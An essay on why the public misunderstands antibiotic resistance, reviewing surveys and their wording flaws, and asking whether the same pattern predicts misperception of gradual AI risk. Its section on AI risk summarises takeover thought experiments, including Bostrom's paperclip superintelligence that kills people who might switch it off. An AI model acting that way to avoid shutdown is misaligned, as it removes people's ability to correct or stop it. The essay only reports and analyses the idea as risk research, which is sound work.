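# Public misperception of antibiotic resistance as an analogue for gradual AI risk

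## Antibiotic resistance, diffuse AI risk and the argument that links them

Antibiotic resistance is the ability of bacteria to survive a drug that used to kill them. It makes infections harder to treat and kills about a million people a year. Some bacteria now survive every available drug. Surveys have found that many people think the patient's body becomes resistant as it "gets used to" the drug, when in fact the bacteria become resistant. People also tend to see resistance as a danger to others rather than to themselves.

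The public's misunderstanding of antibiotic resistance could be peculiar to medicine, or it could come from features that resistance shares with other slow-building risks. Some of the risks that researchers see in artificial intelligence (AI) may have those features too. An AI system that millions of people use might do a little harm in each of millions of places, with no identifiable accident or attack. If people misunderstand resistance because its harm is spread out in this way, they may also misunderstand this kind of AI risk.

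Antimicrobial resistance (AMR) is a wider term than antibiotic resistance. The UK government's *ESPAUR report 2024 to 2025* (2025) explains in its lay summary that antimicrobials are medicines against germs of any kind, including viruses, fungi and parasites, and that antibiotics are the ones for bacteria. Official figures often use the label AMR even when they cover only bacteria.

### Selection and spread

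The cells in a large population of bacteria always vary, and random mutation may give a few of them a trait that lets them survive a particular drug, such as an enzyme that breaks the drug down. The trait brings no benefit while the drug is absent. When the patient takes the drug, it kills the susceptible cells, and the resistant ones multiply in the space left behind. Biologists call this process selection.

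A hypothetical example shows how quickly resistance can increase. Suppose an infection consists of 1,000,000 bacteria, 10 of them resistant, and a course of the drug kills 99.9% of the susceptible bacteria and none of the resistant ones. The surviving bacteria of both kinds multiply at the same rate until there are 1,000,000 again, and the patient takes a second course.

| Stage (invented numbers, rounded) | Susceptible | Resistant | Resistant share |
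|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 999,990 | 10 | 0.001% |
| After the first course | 1,000 | 10 | about 1% |
| After regrowth | 990,100 | 9,900 | about 1% |
| After the second course | 990 | 9,900 | about 91% |

The resistant share jumps from 1% after the first course to 91% after the second, although the drug does the same thing both times. Each course divides the number of susceptible bacteria by 1,000 and leaves the resistant ones alone, so it multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria by 1,000. That ratio starts at roughly 1 to 100,000, rises to 1 to 100 after the first course, and reaches 10 to 1 after the second. After another regrowth, a third course would take it to 10,000 to 1.

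A doctor would see only whether the drug works. The first course kills 99.9% of all the bacteria present and the second about 98.9%, so treatment still seems to work nearly as well as before, but the third course would kill only about 9%.

Real infections are more complicated than this example. The immune system usually clears many of the surviving bacteria, and resistant strains often grow more slowly than their rivals when no drug is present. But the example is right about the main point, which is that the mix of bacteria changed without any change in the individual bacteria or the patient's body.

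Resistant bacteria spread from person to person, so someone who has never taken the drug can catch an infection that already resists it. Bacteria also pass resistance genes to one another. These genes often sit on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the main chromosome, and one bacterium can transfer a copy of the plasmid to another, sometimes of a different species. A course of antibiotics for a chest infection also acts on harmless bacteria in the gut. It can make a resistance gene common there, and the gene can later spread to a species that causes disease.

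The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a 2025 catalogue of long-term threats to the country, describes how resistant strains and genes move between people and animals and through the environment. It lists indiscriminate antibiotic use, weak infection control and poor sanitation as factors that worsen resistance. By its figures, human consumption of antibiotics rose by 46% worldwide between 2000 and 2018, although it has fallen in the UK in recent years.

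### How many people it kills

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, provides the latest global estimates and covers 204 countries and territories. It estimates that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 were attributable to resistance, meaning they would not have occurred had the infection been treatable. It also estimates that 4.71 million deaths, including those 1.14 million, were associated with resistance, meaning a resistant infection played a part. Both figures come from statistical models, which also cover countries without data, and the range for attributable deaths is 1.00 to 1.28 million.

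The team forecast 39.1 million attributable deaths (range 33.0 to 46.0 million) and 169 million associated deaths from 2025 to 2050. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Antibiotiques* (2026) reported at the start of that year's awareness week in November that the World Health Organization (WHO) was still citing the 39 million figure.

In the study's forecast, annual attributable deaths rise to 1.91 million in 2050, nearly 70% more than in 2022, mostly because the population grows and ages. The age-adjusted death rate falls over the same period, from 14.2 to 12.4 per 100,000, so the forecast does not quite show that resistance is running out of control.

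The past looks similar. Annual deaths associated with resistance rose by only 163,000 between 1990 and 2019, to 4.94 million. Growing resistance would have added 675,000 deaths by itself, and a larger and older population about 2.5 million. A fall in the death rate from sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, reduced the total by about 3.1 million. So resistance did get worse, but general progress against infection offset most of the effect on total deaths.

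In 2016 the Review on Antimicrobial Resistance forecast that 10 million people a year could die from resistant infections by 2050. The estimate is still cited, though it drew scientific criticism. The newer forecast for 2050 is about a fifth as high for deaths attributable to resistance, but its figure for associated deaths, 8.22 million, is fairly close to the older estimate.

Narrower counts also have weaknesses. In 2023, one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in WHO's surveillance system was resistant to standard antibiotics, but 48% of countries did not report to the system that year, a limit that *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* stresses. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now estimates more than 50,000 deaths from AMR a year, compared with 35,000 in its 2019 report. The agency changed its methods between the two estimates, according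 to PhillyVoice's *Superbugs are becoming a bigger public health threat, CDC warns* (2026), so they do not establish a trend.

### Sudden and gradual risk from AI

Diffuse AI risk is risk from AI that builds up through many small uses and decisions, with no single event or culprit. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) explains in detail how such risk could become very serious. Existential risks are those that could end in human extinction or in a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Kasirzadeh divides existential risks from AI into two types by how they would lead to either outcome.

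Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized, in which a superintelligent system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system has no malice toward people, but it kills them because they might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material.

The accumulative hypothesis holds that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Many AI systems, none of which has to be especially powerful, each do local damage. This damage spreads through particular clusters of institutions, and the separate problems then make one another worse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

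The worked scenario is called "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its risks: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It is set in 2040. Fake video and tailored propaganda have made it nearly impossible to argue from shared facts. Criminals use networks of badly secured household devices to launch cyberattacks. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and trading algorithms have made markets unstable. Society withstands these harms until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets then crash, riots follow, and governments that have lost public trust fail to organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

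This is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh leaves estimating probabilities to other work. Somebody orchestrates the attack on the grids, but the weakening beforehand is diffuse, and because of it society may not survive a blackout that it might otherwise have survived. A slow decline in how well people can tell true reports from false ones would count as diffuse harm even if nothing ever collapsed. So would what other writers call gradual disempowerment, a piecemeal loss of human influence over institutions that come to run on AI.

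One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that humanity has survived the collapse of civilisations before. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a regional crisis that became global. This seems a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody would recover from it. Another objection is that no one could keep track of so many small effects. The reply is that someone should start tracking them, much as financial regulators watch for risks that build up across the banking system.

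Some researchers expect the main danger to be sudden. Bostrom warns of a superintelligence that destroys humanity because its makers gave it the wrong goals, and Toby Ord, another philosopher of existential risk, defines a catastrophe as a single decisive event. If they are right, the comparison with antibiotics covers the lesser part of the problem, even if it is accurate. But AI could pose both sudden and gradual dangers. Kasirzadeh wants central control over the most advanced systems to guard against sudden catastrophe, and a network of sector-by-sector monitors to guard against gradual harm.

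The UK government's 2025 analysis lists 26 "chronic risks", including both antimicrobial resistance and the "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence". It defines chronic risks as longer-term challenges that erode the economy, the community, the way of life or national security. Acute risks, which are severe enough to require an emergency response, go in a separate National Risk Register. Officials thought the usual method of assessing a risk by its probability and impact worked less well for chronic risks, because they are systemic and have no clear end, so they used scenarios and expert workshops instead.

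This is a precedent for treating the two together, but a weak one. The list also includes terrorism, plant pests and skills shortages. The AI entry covers both gradual harms, such as job losses and biased decisions, and sudden ones, such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. Officials also gave examples of how each risk connects with others, but they didn't link AI and antibiotic resistance in either entry.

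### The argument

The case for expecting the public to misread diffuse AI risk has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The public misperceives antibiotic resistance.
2. It does so because resistance is invisible, delayed and collectively produced.
3. Diffuse AI risk is also invisible, delayed and collectively produced.
4. So the public will probably misperceive diffuse AI risk too.

Premise 1 combines two errors that a person can easily make separately. The first is about the mechanism of resistance and consists of the resistant-body belief, the mistaken idea that resistance is a change in the patient. The second is about who is in danger. Survey wording may considerably affect how common the first error appears. In *General Perceptions and Knowledge of Antibiotic Resistance and Antibiotic Use Behavior*, McCracken, Tucker and colleagues (2023) asked a highly educated sample of US adults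 to define resistance in their own words, and only 7% described a body immune to antibiotics, while 35% described bacteria adapting.

The invented infection above has all three features in premise 2. Nobody can see the resistant share rise from 0.001% to 1%, which fits AMR's nickname, the "Silent Pandemic", repeated in *Systematic review on genomic insights into antimicrobial resistance in ESKAPE pathogens*. The harm arrives one or more courses later, perhaps in a different patient. It is also collectively produced, because each course adds only a little to a problem that everyone who needs the drug will share. Economists would call the drug's effectiveness a commons, a resource open to many that each user depletes for the others.

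The "because" in premise 2 matters, since resistance could have all three features and still confuse the public for another reason. Perhaps the word "resistance" misleads people because they already know it from talk of the body's resistance to disease. Premise 1 would then still be true, but the argument would fail, because a confusing word in medicine gives no reason to expect confusion about AI.

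Premise 3 is only about diffuse risk. An office that lets a chatbot draft its reports does no noticeable harm. If a million offices doing the same causes harm, that harm appears later and can't be attributed to any particular office. The argument implies nothing about how people would see a superintelligence seizing a power grid, which is not a diffuse risk.

The conclusion is a prediction about beliefs, so researchers can check it against surveys of what people think about AI now, without waiting to learn whether the risk was real. The prediction is vaguer than it looks, though. The belief that the harm will fall on somebody else translates directly from antibiotics to AI, but the belief that the body becomes resistant, rather than the bacteria, doesn't, because it is a specific mistake about where resistance develops. Anyone who predicts a similar mistake about AI has to say what it would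 be.

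## The belief that the body becomes resistant

The best-known evidence that the public misunderstands antibiotic resistance is a survey WHO ran in the autumn of 2015 in 12 countries, two from each of its six regions. The full report, *Antibiotic Resistance* (2015), covers 9,772 people. In seven of the countries, including China, India and Russia, people answered online. In the other five, where fewer people use the internet, interviewers approached people in the street.

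The questions were closed, so respondents judged statements or chose answers that WHO supplied instead of explaining resistance in their own words. Eight of the statements were about resistance itself.

| Statement (shortened) | Correct answer | Said true | Said false | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance occurs when your body becomes resistant | False | 76% | 12% | 13% |
| Many infections are becoming more resistant | True | 72% | 13% | 16% |
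| Infections with resistant bacteria can be very hard to treat | True | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Resistance could make surgery and cancer treatment more dangerous | True | 67% | 11% | 22% |
| Resistance could affect me or my family | True | 64% | 20% | 17% |
| Resistant bacteria can spread from person to person | True | 44% | 31% | 26% |
| Resistance is only a problem for regular users of antibiotics | False | 44% | 39% | 17% |
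| Resistance is an issue in other countries but not here | False | 19% | 62% | 19% |

About three-quarters of respondents endorsed the false belief that the body becomes resistant to antibiotics. Agreement ranged from 55% in Russia, where another 24% said they didn't know, to 86% in Viet Nam.

In the WHO survey, 57% of respondents also agreed that there was not much people like them could do to stop resistance, and 64% expected medical experts to solve the problem before it became too serious. About two-thirds thought they weren't at risk of a resistant infection as long as they took their antibiotics correctly. This figure is 66% in the news release (WHO, 2015) and 63% in the full report.

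WHO calls all these figures estimates and warns that they don't represent the regions or the world. It filled quotas for age and sex instead of choosing people at random, and 65% of the Sudanese respondents were aged 16 to 24.

*A systematic review of the public's knowledge and beliefs about antibiotic resistance* (McCullough, Parekh and colleagues, 2015), published at about the same time, covered 54 older studies with 55,225 participants. It reported that a median of 88% believed that resistance is a change in the human body. Only two of the studies had measured this, so the size of the review adds almost no support for the figure. The evidence on overuse was better, because 11 studies had measured it, and a median of 70% knew that excessive use of antibiotics causes resistance.

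Several teams have since put WHO's statement to other groups of people, with similar results. Michaelidou, Karageorgos and Tsioutis (2020), in *Antibiotic Use and Antibiotic Resistance*, surveyed 614 people in Cyprus, and 70.7% accepted the statement, although about four in five had been through higher education. *Antibiotic Knowledge, Antibiotic Resistance Knowledge, and Antibiotic Use* found that 70.8% accepted it in Bangkok. In Jordan, *Public Health Literacy, Knowledge, and Awareness Regarding Antibiotic Use and Antimicrobial Resistance* reported 85.8%, and Al-Hajaya, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reported 84.8% in *Antibiotic Knowledge and Non-Prescription Antibiotic Use Among Jordanian Adults*. Although the second Jordanian survey was published in 2026, 962 of its 1,031 participants answered in 2023. Participants found the survey through social media groups, so they weren't a random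 sample.

These surveys show that people in many places react to the statement in the same way. That consistency doesn't establish whether the statement measures their beliefs well, because a flaw in the wording would affect every survey that reused it.

### How far the wording raises the figure

People who have no opinion about a statement often agree with it, especially if it sounds sensible. Survey researchers call this tendency acquiescence, and Michaelidou and colleagues mention it as a limitation of their survey. WHO's statement about the body is particularly easy to agree with because it combines a false claim with a true one. In full, it says that resistance occurs when the body becomes resistant to antibiotics "and they no longer work as well". Someone who knows only that overused antibiotics stop working may answer "true" without thinking about whether the body or the bacteria have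 changed.

An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that out of 100 people, 36 hold the resistant-body belief, 12 know that it is wrong and 52 have never thought about it. If 40 of those 52 answer "true" because the statement sounds right, and the other 12 answer "don't know", then 76% will have answered "true", the same as in WHO's survey, although only 36% held the belief beforehand.

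Political scientists have measured acquiescence by randomly giving respondents either a statement or its opposite. In surveys about conspiracy theories and political falsehoods, it inflated the apparent prevalence of some beliefs by half or more. If it also inflated WHO's 76% by half, the true share would be about 51%. This is only a rough guide, since people may answer medical questions differently from political ones.

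Many people in WHO's survey seem to have been guessing. In Nigeria, only 38% of respondents had heard the term "antibiotic resistance", but 81% accepted the statement about how it occurs. So at least 43% agreed with an explanation of something whose name they didn't recognise, although some may have known it as "drug resistance". However, no more than 19% can have answered "true" every time, because only 19% accepted that resistance was a problem in other countries but not in their own. Any larger effect from a tendency to agree would have to come from people who agree only when they are unsure.

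Open questions avoid the problem and have produced much lower figures. In the US survey by McCracken and colleagues, 46 of the 635 people who offered a definition (7%) described a body immune to antibiotics. Another 10% wrote only that antibiotics become ineffective, 22% wrote about misuse, and 3% gave some other wrong answer. Some of these people may have had the body in mind without mentioning it, but even if all of them held the resistant-body belief, the total would be about 43%, since the remaining 57% wrote about bacteria.

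This survey probably understates how common the belief is. Of the respondents, 45% had a master's degree or higher, compared with 12–13% of the US population, and belief in bodily immunity was a little more common (10%) among those without a bachelor's degree. All the respondents were on a register of people interested in taking part in research. Their invitation was to join a panel on "combating antibiotic-resistant bacteria", which may have revealed that it is the bacteria that become resistant.

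Other studies that asked open questions also sampled groups unlike the general public. In *Knowledge, beliefs and practices on antibiotic use and resistance*, 10.6% of the Sri Lankan trainee nurses who defined resistance in their own terms wrote that humans become resistant. The share was 2.6% among Sri Lankan medical students in *Investigating the drivers for antibiotic use and misuse amongst medical undergraduates*. One would hope for low figures from both groups, given their training. The patients in *Patient perceptions of phage therapy for diabetic foot infection* are closer to the general public, and 3 of the 41 who named causes of resistance suggested that the body becomes immune. But the question was about causes, and someone who answers "overuse" could still believe that overuse changes the body.

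The belief also comes up readily in long interviews, where people use their own words. It was the main theme when researchers interviewed 121 patients in nine European countries. In British interviews and focus groups for the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, most participants who had heard of resistance thought it happened to their body, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Antibiotic resistance poorly communicated and widely misunderstood*. In Penang, Malaysia, most of the people interviewed for *Low-income community knowledge, attitudes and perceptions regarding antibiotics and antibiotic resistance* understood resistance as the body becoming used to antibiotics. These people weren't given a statement to agree with, so acquiescence can't be the whole explanation. However, they weren't chosen to represent the wider population, so these studies can show that the belief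 is real but not how common it is.

Many people may think that both the body and the bacteria become resistant. In WHO's survey, 76% accepted the statement about the body and 70% accepted that resistant bacteria cause infections that are hard to treat, so at least 46% accepted both. The same may be true in Sweden. For *Knowledge and Attitudes towards Antibiotic Use and Resistance*, Vallin, Polyzoi and colleagues (2016) sent a questionnaire to 2,500 randomly chosen people, and 94% of those who replied knew that bacteria can become resistant. Yet the Penang study lists Sweden among the places where most survey participants said that the body becomes used to antibiotics.

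In *Understanding antibiotic use and antimicrobial resistance*, Toska, Kourneta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 120 outpatients at a Greek health centre. Of these, 75.0% agreed that antimicrobial resistance is the resistance of microbes to antibiotics, and 29.2% agreed that it is the resistance of humans to microbes. The second statement describes ordinary immunity to disease, so a patient who thought that the body gets used to antibiotics could reasonably have rejected it. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that this belief is rare, and it can't replace WHO's.

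Even people who confidently give a wrong answer may not have a settled belief. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2022) questioned people more than once about well-studied topics such as climate change and vaccine side effects. Those who said they were 100% certain of a falsehood still changed their answers a good deal over time. WHO questioned each person only once, so its survey has no comparable check. The fairest reading is that many people think of resistance as something that happens to the body, that many more will agree with the idea when a survey suggests it, and that nobody knows how many are in each group.

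### How people reason from the belief

The 121 patients in the European interviews were adults who had recently seen a clinician about symptoms of a chest infection. They most often described resistance as a person's body no longer responding to the drug. Fewer correctly described it as a change in bacteria. Almost all the patients blamed the overuse of antibiotics, whichever explanation they gave.

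Their reasoning makes sense if one accepts that the body gets used to things it meets often. On this view, each course of antibiotics makes the body a little more used to the drug, and eventually the drug will fail when the person badly needs it, so people should take antibiotics only when they have to. Health agencies give the same advice, and a person who holds this belief can arrive at it without knowing anything about bacteria.

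That may be why the public does fairly well on questions about overuse. *Global and regional knowledge of antibiotic use and resistance* (Auta, Adewuyi and colleagues) pools 227 studies from 98 countries, published between 2015 and 2025. It estimates that 72.5% of people know that unnecessary use makes antibiotics less effective, but only 39.1% know that resistant bacteria can spread from one person to another.

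The belief that the body becomes resistant leads people to misunderstand how resistance spreads. If resistance were a body getting used to a drug, it couldn't pass to anyone else, and a person who took few antibiotics would be safe. *‘I don’t know if we can really, really change that’* reports that participants in French focus groups said that people who take too many antibiotics suffer from "habituation", and were sure that one person couldn't transmit resistance to another. Most people in the British interviews did not think that they overused antibiotics, so they assumed that resistance would not be a problem for them. Two of WHO's other findings also fit this reasoning, since 44% of respondents thought that resistance was a problem only for people who take antibiotics regularly, and roughly two-thirds thought that correct use protected them.

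The Greek survey suggests that the mistake about the body doesn't fully explain the mistake about who is in danger, so correcting the first may not correct the second. Although 75.0% of the patients placed resistance in microbes, 49.2% said that it can't pass from person to person, and only 17.5% said that it can. At least 24% were therefore right about microbes but wrong about spread. The sample is small, but it shows that a person can learn that microbes become resistant without realizing that resistance can therefore spread to other people.

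The belief also changes whom an unnecessary course of antibiotics seems to harm. If the body became resistant, the harm would fall on the person who takes the drug, which would give that person a selfish reason to be careful.

### What the belief gets right

People who have recently taken antibiotics do face a higher risk that the next course won't work. *Effect of antibiotic prescribing in primary care on antimicrobial resistance in individual patients* (Costelloe, Metcalfe and colleagues, BMJ, 2010) reviewed 24 studies and compared the odds of carrying resistant bacteria in patients who had recently taken antibiotics and patients who had not. It reported the difference as an odds ratio, in which 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds are twice as high for the patients who had taken them.

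For urinary tract bacteria, the odds ratio was 2.5 within two months of treatment and 1.33 within twelve months. For respiratory tract bacteria, it was 2.4 for both periods, although those studies had fewer participants and the estimates are less certain. If 20% of untreated patients carried resistant urinary bacteria, these odds ratios would mean that about 38% of patients treated within the past two months carried them, and 25% of those treated within the past twelve months.

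Most of the 24 studies only observed patients, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the gap. People in poor health take more antibiotics and also spend more time in hospitals, where they can pick up resistant bacteria. But selection should also produce such a gap, because resistant bacteria make up a larger share of the bacteria in and on a patient for some time after a course of antibiotics.

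Someone who says "I've had too many antibiotics, so they won't work on me next time" may be right about the risk and wrong only about the reason. Experience doesn't correct the belief, partly because a person's overuse can make their own later treatment fail, as they expected. A resistant infection caught from somebody else would contradict the belief, but patients can rarely tell where a resistant strain came from.

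### The dispute over finishing the course

Surveys of this kind also test whether people know to finish a course of antibiotics. In 2015, 32% of WHO's respondents said they should stop when they felt better. WHO counted this as a mistake because, it said, a full course is necessary to kill all the bacteria, and stopping early favours those with some natural resistance. When Keiji Fukuda, then WHO's special representative for antimicrobial resistance, presented the survey, he said that a full course makes a patient's antibiotic use least likely to add to resistance (CIDRAP, *WHO survey shows antibiotic resistance myths common*, 2015).

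Some specialists think this is wrong for most common infections. In *The antibiotic course has had its day*, also in the BMJ, the infectious-disease researcher Martin Llewelyn and colleagues (2017) argued that there was little evidence that stopping early encourages resistance, and that taking antibiotics for longer than necessary increases the risk. Their case depends on the normally harmless bacteria in the gut and on the skin, which far outnumber those causing the infection. Every extra day of treatment gives resistant strains of these bacteria more of an advantage, and some of the species can cause disease later.

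The traditional advice holds up better for infections such as tuberculosis, in which incomplete treatment can allow the bacteria causing the disease to become resistant. There can also be good reasons to finish a course apart from resistance, since an infection may return if treatment ends too soon. So a patient shouldn't conclude from the dispute that it is safe to stop at will. McCracken and colleagues suggest that campaigns should put less emphasis on completing a course and more on not starting one without a prescription.

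Asking whether people should finish a course of antibiotics partly tests whether they have heard the official advice. In Cyprus, 87% of respondents knew that they should take the full course, but 70.7% accepted the statement that the body becomes resistant. People can evidently learn the rule without learning how resistance works. A survey that combines such answers into a single knowledge score may rank someone who remembers a slogan above someone who has thought sensibly about selection.

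### Where the belief comes from

The word "resistance" is a likely source of this belief, because it has an older sense, the body's resistance to disease, and the phrase "antibiotic resistance" does not mention bacteria. In "insulin resistance", by contrast, the body does stop responding. In the survey *Omani senior secondary school students’ knowledge of and attitudes to antibiotic resistance*, about a quarter of the responses treated resistance as something good. Some students said that it wasn't a problem because it destroys diseases or strengthens immunity, and one called it "the cure for the body". *A Narrative Review of Antibiotic Prescribing Practices in Primary Care Settings* reports that patients in South Africa have understood the term as immunity, as a drug that doesn't suit them and occasionally as an allergy.

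The belief turns up in too many languages for the double meaning of the English word to explain it. Translations may carry the same double meaning, as the Omani answers suggest, but it would be surprising if they all did. Researchers have begun to test alternatives to the word, but a better one may not remove the mistake if the word is only part of the cause.

The belief may also come from experience with other drugs. Coffee, alcohol, sleeping pills and strong painkillers all have less effect on people who take them regularly, because the body adapts, which doctors call tolerance. Someone who knows about tolerance and finds that an antibiotic has stopped working can explain it the same way, and nothing about the illness contradicts that explanation. A mother in Laos, interviewed for *Perceptions and reported practices of pregnant women and mothers*, described resistance as a medicine that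 works at first and "fails the second time". She had seen her son's pneumonia fail to respond to one antibiotic and then clear up with another. The French participants also drew on their own experience or a relative's when they tried to explain the term.

Some people seem to have stretched the idea of tolerance into a kind of side effect. In *Exploring patients' adherence to antibiotics by understanding their health knowledge*, several patients said they were "afraid of becoming resistant" after repeated courses, as though resistance were an illness that the drug might give them. In *Perspectives of Immigrants and Native Dutch on Antibiotic Use*, a few focus group participants in the Netherlands thought that the body makes antibodies against antibiotics. This sounds more like an immune reaction than like tolerance, so people may be drawing on other familiar processes too.

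Health workers may also reinforce the belief. Half of the people in WHO's survey who knew the term "antibiotic resistance" had heard it from a doctor or nurse. The South African review describes interviews in which both prescribers and patients tended to see resistance as a problem of the individual patient. That is a natural way to talk in a consultation, where the practical question is which drug will work for the patient.

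The argument about AI depends on the remaining explanation, which is that people misunderstand resistance because the process is hidden and slow. This must be partly true, since hardly anyone would think that the body had changed if patients could watch the susceptible bacteria die and the resistant ones take over. But the hidden process explains only why people don't know what happens, not why so many of them assume that the body gets used to the drug. Explaining that assumption requires something like the word or the experience of tolerance.

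Researchers could try to separate these explanations by asking people about weeds that survive a weedkiller. Selection among weeds is also gradual, and nobody can see the genes involved, but there is no patient who might get used to the chemical. If people correctly said that the weeds become resistant, slowness and invisibility would not be enough to produce the mistake. If they said that the soil gets used to the weedkiller, the hidden process would look like a more important cause.

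On present evidence, the word "resistance" and people's experience of drug tolerance seem to better explain why they believe the body becomes resistant to antibiotics. Neither has a clear counterpart in AI. The phrase "AI risk" doesn't suggest a change in the user's body, and people don't find that AI stops working for them as a drug can after repeated use. To that extent, the belief about antibiotics gives little reason to expect a similar error about AI.

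A weaker expectation is still plausible. People who can't observe a process tend to explain it by one they know, and they could do the same with diffuse AI risk. For instance, they might blame a faulty product or a careless user for a harm that builds up across millions of uses, because those are familiar explanations for technology going wrong. But this example is a guess, and the research on antibiotics offers no evidence about which familiar explanation people would choose.

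## Whether people underrate the threat

People could misunderstand how resistance works and still judge its danger correctly. Surveys have used three methods to check whether people underrate the threat: asking how serious the problem is in general, asking whether people expect it to harm them, and comparing it with other causes of death.

A person can score high on one of these measures and low on another without being inconsistent. A student in London might reasonably think that resistance is a grave problem for the world, that it is unlikely to harm her this year, and that heart disease kills far more people. So a low score on one measure doesn't show that people underrate the threat on the others.

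### Six names for the same threat

Krockow, Cheng and colleagues (2023) make the most direct comparison with other dangers in *Existing terminology related to antimicrobial resistance fails to evoke risk perceptions and be remembered*. They surveyed 237 people in the United States in May 2020 and 924 people in the UK in November 2021, both online. The US survey took anyone who signed up through a website that pays people for small tasks. The UK sample matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity.

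Participants rated 40 health terms for risk on a scale from 1 to 7. Six of the terms were names for resistance, and the others included cancer, Ebola, obesity and drought. After a vocabulary test, they went through a list of 80 terms and marked the ones they remembered rating.

| Term | Risk, US | Risk, UK | Remembered, US | Remembered, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-resistant infections | 5.61 | 5.88 | 80% | 82% |
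| Antibiotic resistance | 5.29 | 5.69 | 88% | 91% |
| Superbugs | 5.22 | 5.60 | 82% | 88% |
| Bacterial resistance | 4.93 | 5.14 | 88% | 89% |
| Antimicrobial resistance | 4.85 | 4.93 | 82% | 83% |
| AMR | 4.36 | 4.13 | 77% | 81% |

Cancer scored 6.65 in the UK, while "AMR" was near the bottom of the 40 terms, along with chicken pox and diarrhoea. Of the six names, "drug-resistant infections" evoked the strongest sense of risk, but people remembered it poorly. They remembered "antibiotic resistance" best, and it came second for risk. The memory scores are a rough measure because participants lost no marks for ticking terms that hadn't appeared, so anyone who ticked all 80 would have scored 100%.

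The team then compared the risk ratings with the number of deaths from each threat worldwide. Participants correctly rated heart disease and cancer among the largest threats, but they overestimated Ebola and malaria and underestimated AMR, which ranked sixth in deaths. Krockow and colleagues conclude that the public's risk perceptions are "miscalibrated" and that AMR urgently needs a new name.

The ratings are better evidence about the name than about the public's view of the threat. The same UK participants rated resistance anywhere from 4.13 to 5.88 depending on what the survey called it, so no single score represents how dangerous they thought it was. Ratings were also higher among people who found a term familiar or easy to process. *We Need to Re-Name Antimicrobial Resistance*, a plain-language account of the study, reports that participants didn't seem to think the term "sounded like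 a big threat". The ratings probably reflect how threatening a term sounded more than a considered view of how many people resistance kills.

The lowest score, for "AMR", may hardly reflect a judgment of risk. The survey labelled 4, the middle of its scale, as "not sure", and "AMR" averaged 4.13 in the UK. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers spread around their average, was only 0.60, about half that of the other five names. With whole-number answers, this average and spread are possible only if at least 60% of participants chose 4. If the published figures are right, most people in the UK sample were probably saying that they didn't know what AMR was.

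Krockow and colleagues thought this problem negligible because only 6% of UK ratings fell on the middle value. But that figure is an average over 40 terms, most of them familiar, and the share could easily have been much higher for one abbreviation that people didn't understand. The problem doesn't affect "antibiotic resistance" in the same way, since its average rating of 5.69 is well above the middle.

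Comparing risk ratings with deaths is also difficult because someone who rates Ebola as very risky may be thinking of what happens to a person who catches it, and Ebola kills about half of those people. That rating would be sensible even though the disease has killed few people overall. It would be an overestimate only if participants were trying to say how many people die.

AMR's rank also depends on whether one counts all deaths associated with it or only those attributable to it. In its introduction, the paper compares 4.95 million deaths associated with AMR in 2019 with 3.3 million attributable to COVID-19 in 2020. Deaths attributable to AMR are well below the COVID-19 figure, at a little over a million a year. AMR probably ranks sixth only if all associated deaths are counted.

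Still, it is hard to explain away the study's finding that even "drug-resistant infections", a name that sounds dangerous and that most people can understand, scored lower than terms for health risks with similar death tolls, such as obesity.

### General and personal concern

When surveys ask about resistance in general, large majorities call it a serious problem. In an early 2024 poll by Research!America, a US group that campaigns for medical research, 45% of respondents were very concerned that antibiotic resistance would make more infections difficult to treat, and another 38% were somewhat concerned. The combined 83% was up from 79% the year before. The question also mentioned infections becoming "even deadly", which may have raised these figures.

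Personal concern looks much lower. In March 2024 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 5,914 UK residents for the UK Health Security Agency, the government's public health agency. According to Ipsos' *Public holds misconceptions about antibiotic resistance*, 42% were concerned about resistance for themselves. Some of the other 58% were probably unsure rather than unconcerned. Asked whether there was anything they could do to keep antibiotics working, 28% were unsure and 26% thought there was nothing.

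These two polls used different questions in different countries, so we can't conclude from them that about half of the people who worry about resistance don't think it will affect them. Another UK survey a few weeks later found no gap nearly as large. For *Differing terminology used to describe antimicrobial resistance can influence comprehension and subsequent behavioural intent*, Grailey, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) showed 4,296 people a short poster about resistance. The poster's title used one of four names for resistance, chosen at random, and the rest was the same for everyone.

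| Name on the poster | Poses a risk to global health | Could impact my own health |
|---|---|---|
| Antimicrobial Resistance – AMR | 79.0% | 72.2% |
| Superbugs | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| Antibiotic Resistance | 84.9% | 79.9% |
| The Antibiotic Crisis | 83.7% | 74.8% |

The gap between perceived risk to the world and to oneself is only 4 to 9 percentage points in this survey. The poster probably helped, because people answered just after reading that the problem was urgent. The question was also easier to agree with, because someone can accept that resistance "could" affect their health without being concerned about it. The 42% in the Ipsos survey and the 72–80% in this one may therefore reflect similar public attitudes.

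Surveys elsewhere give mixed results too. *Public Health Literacy, Knowledge, and Awareness Regarding Antibiotic Use and Antimicrobial Resistance*, a 2021 survey from Jordan, found that 62.6% of respondents were concerned about the effect of resistance on their own and their family's health, while a third couldn't decide whether it was one of the world's most serious problems. Yet 53% thought they were in no danger of a resistant infection if they followed their antibiotic regimen. At least 15% must have been concerned about resistance while also believing that following their regimen would keep them safe from it.

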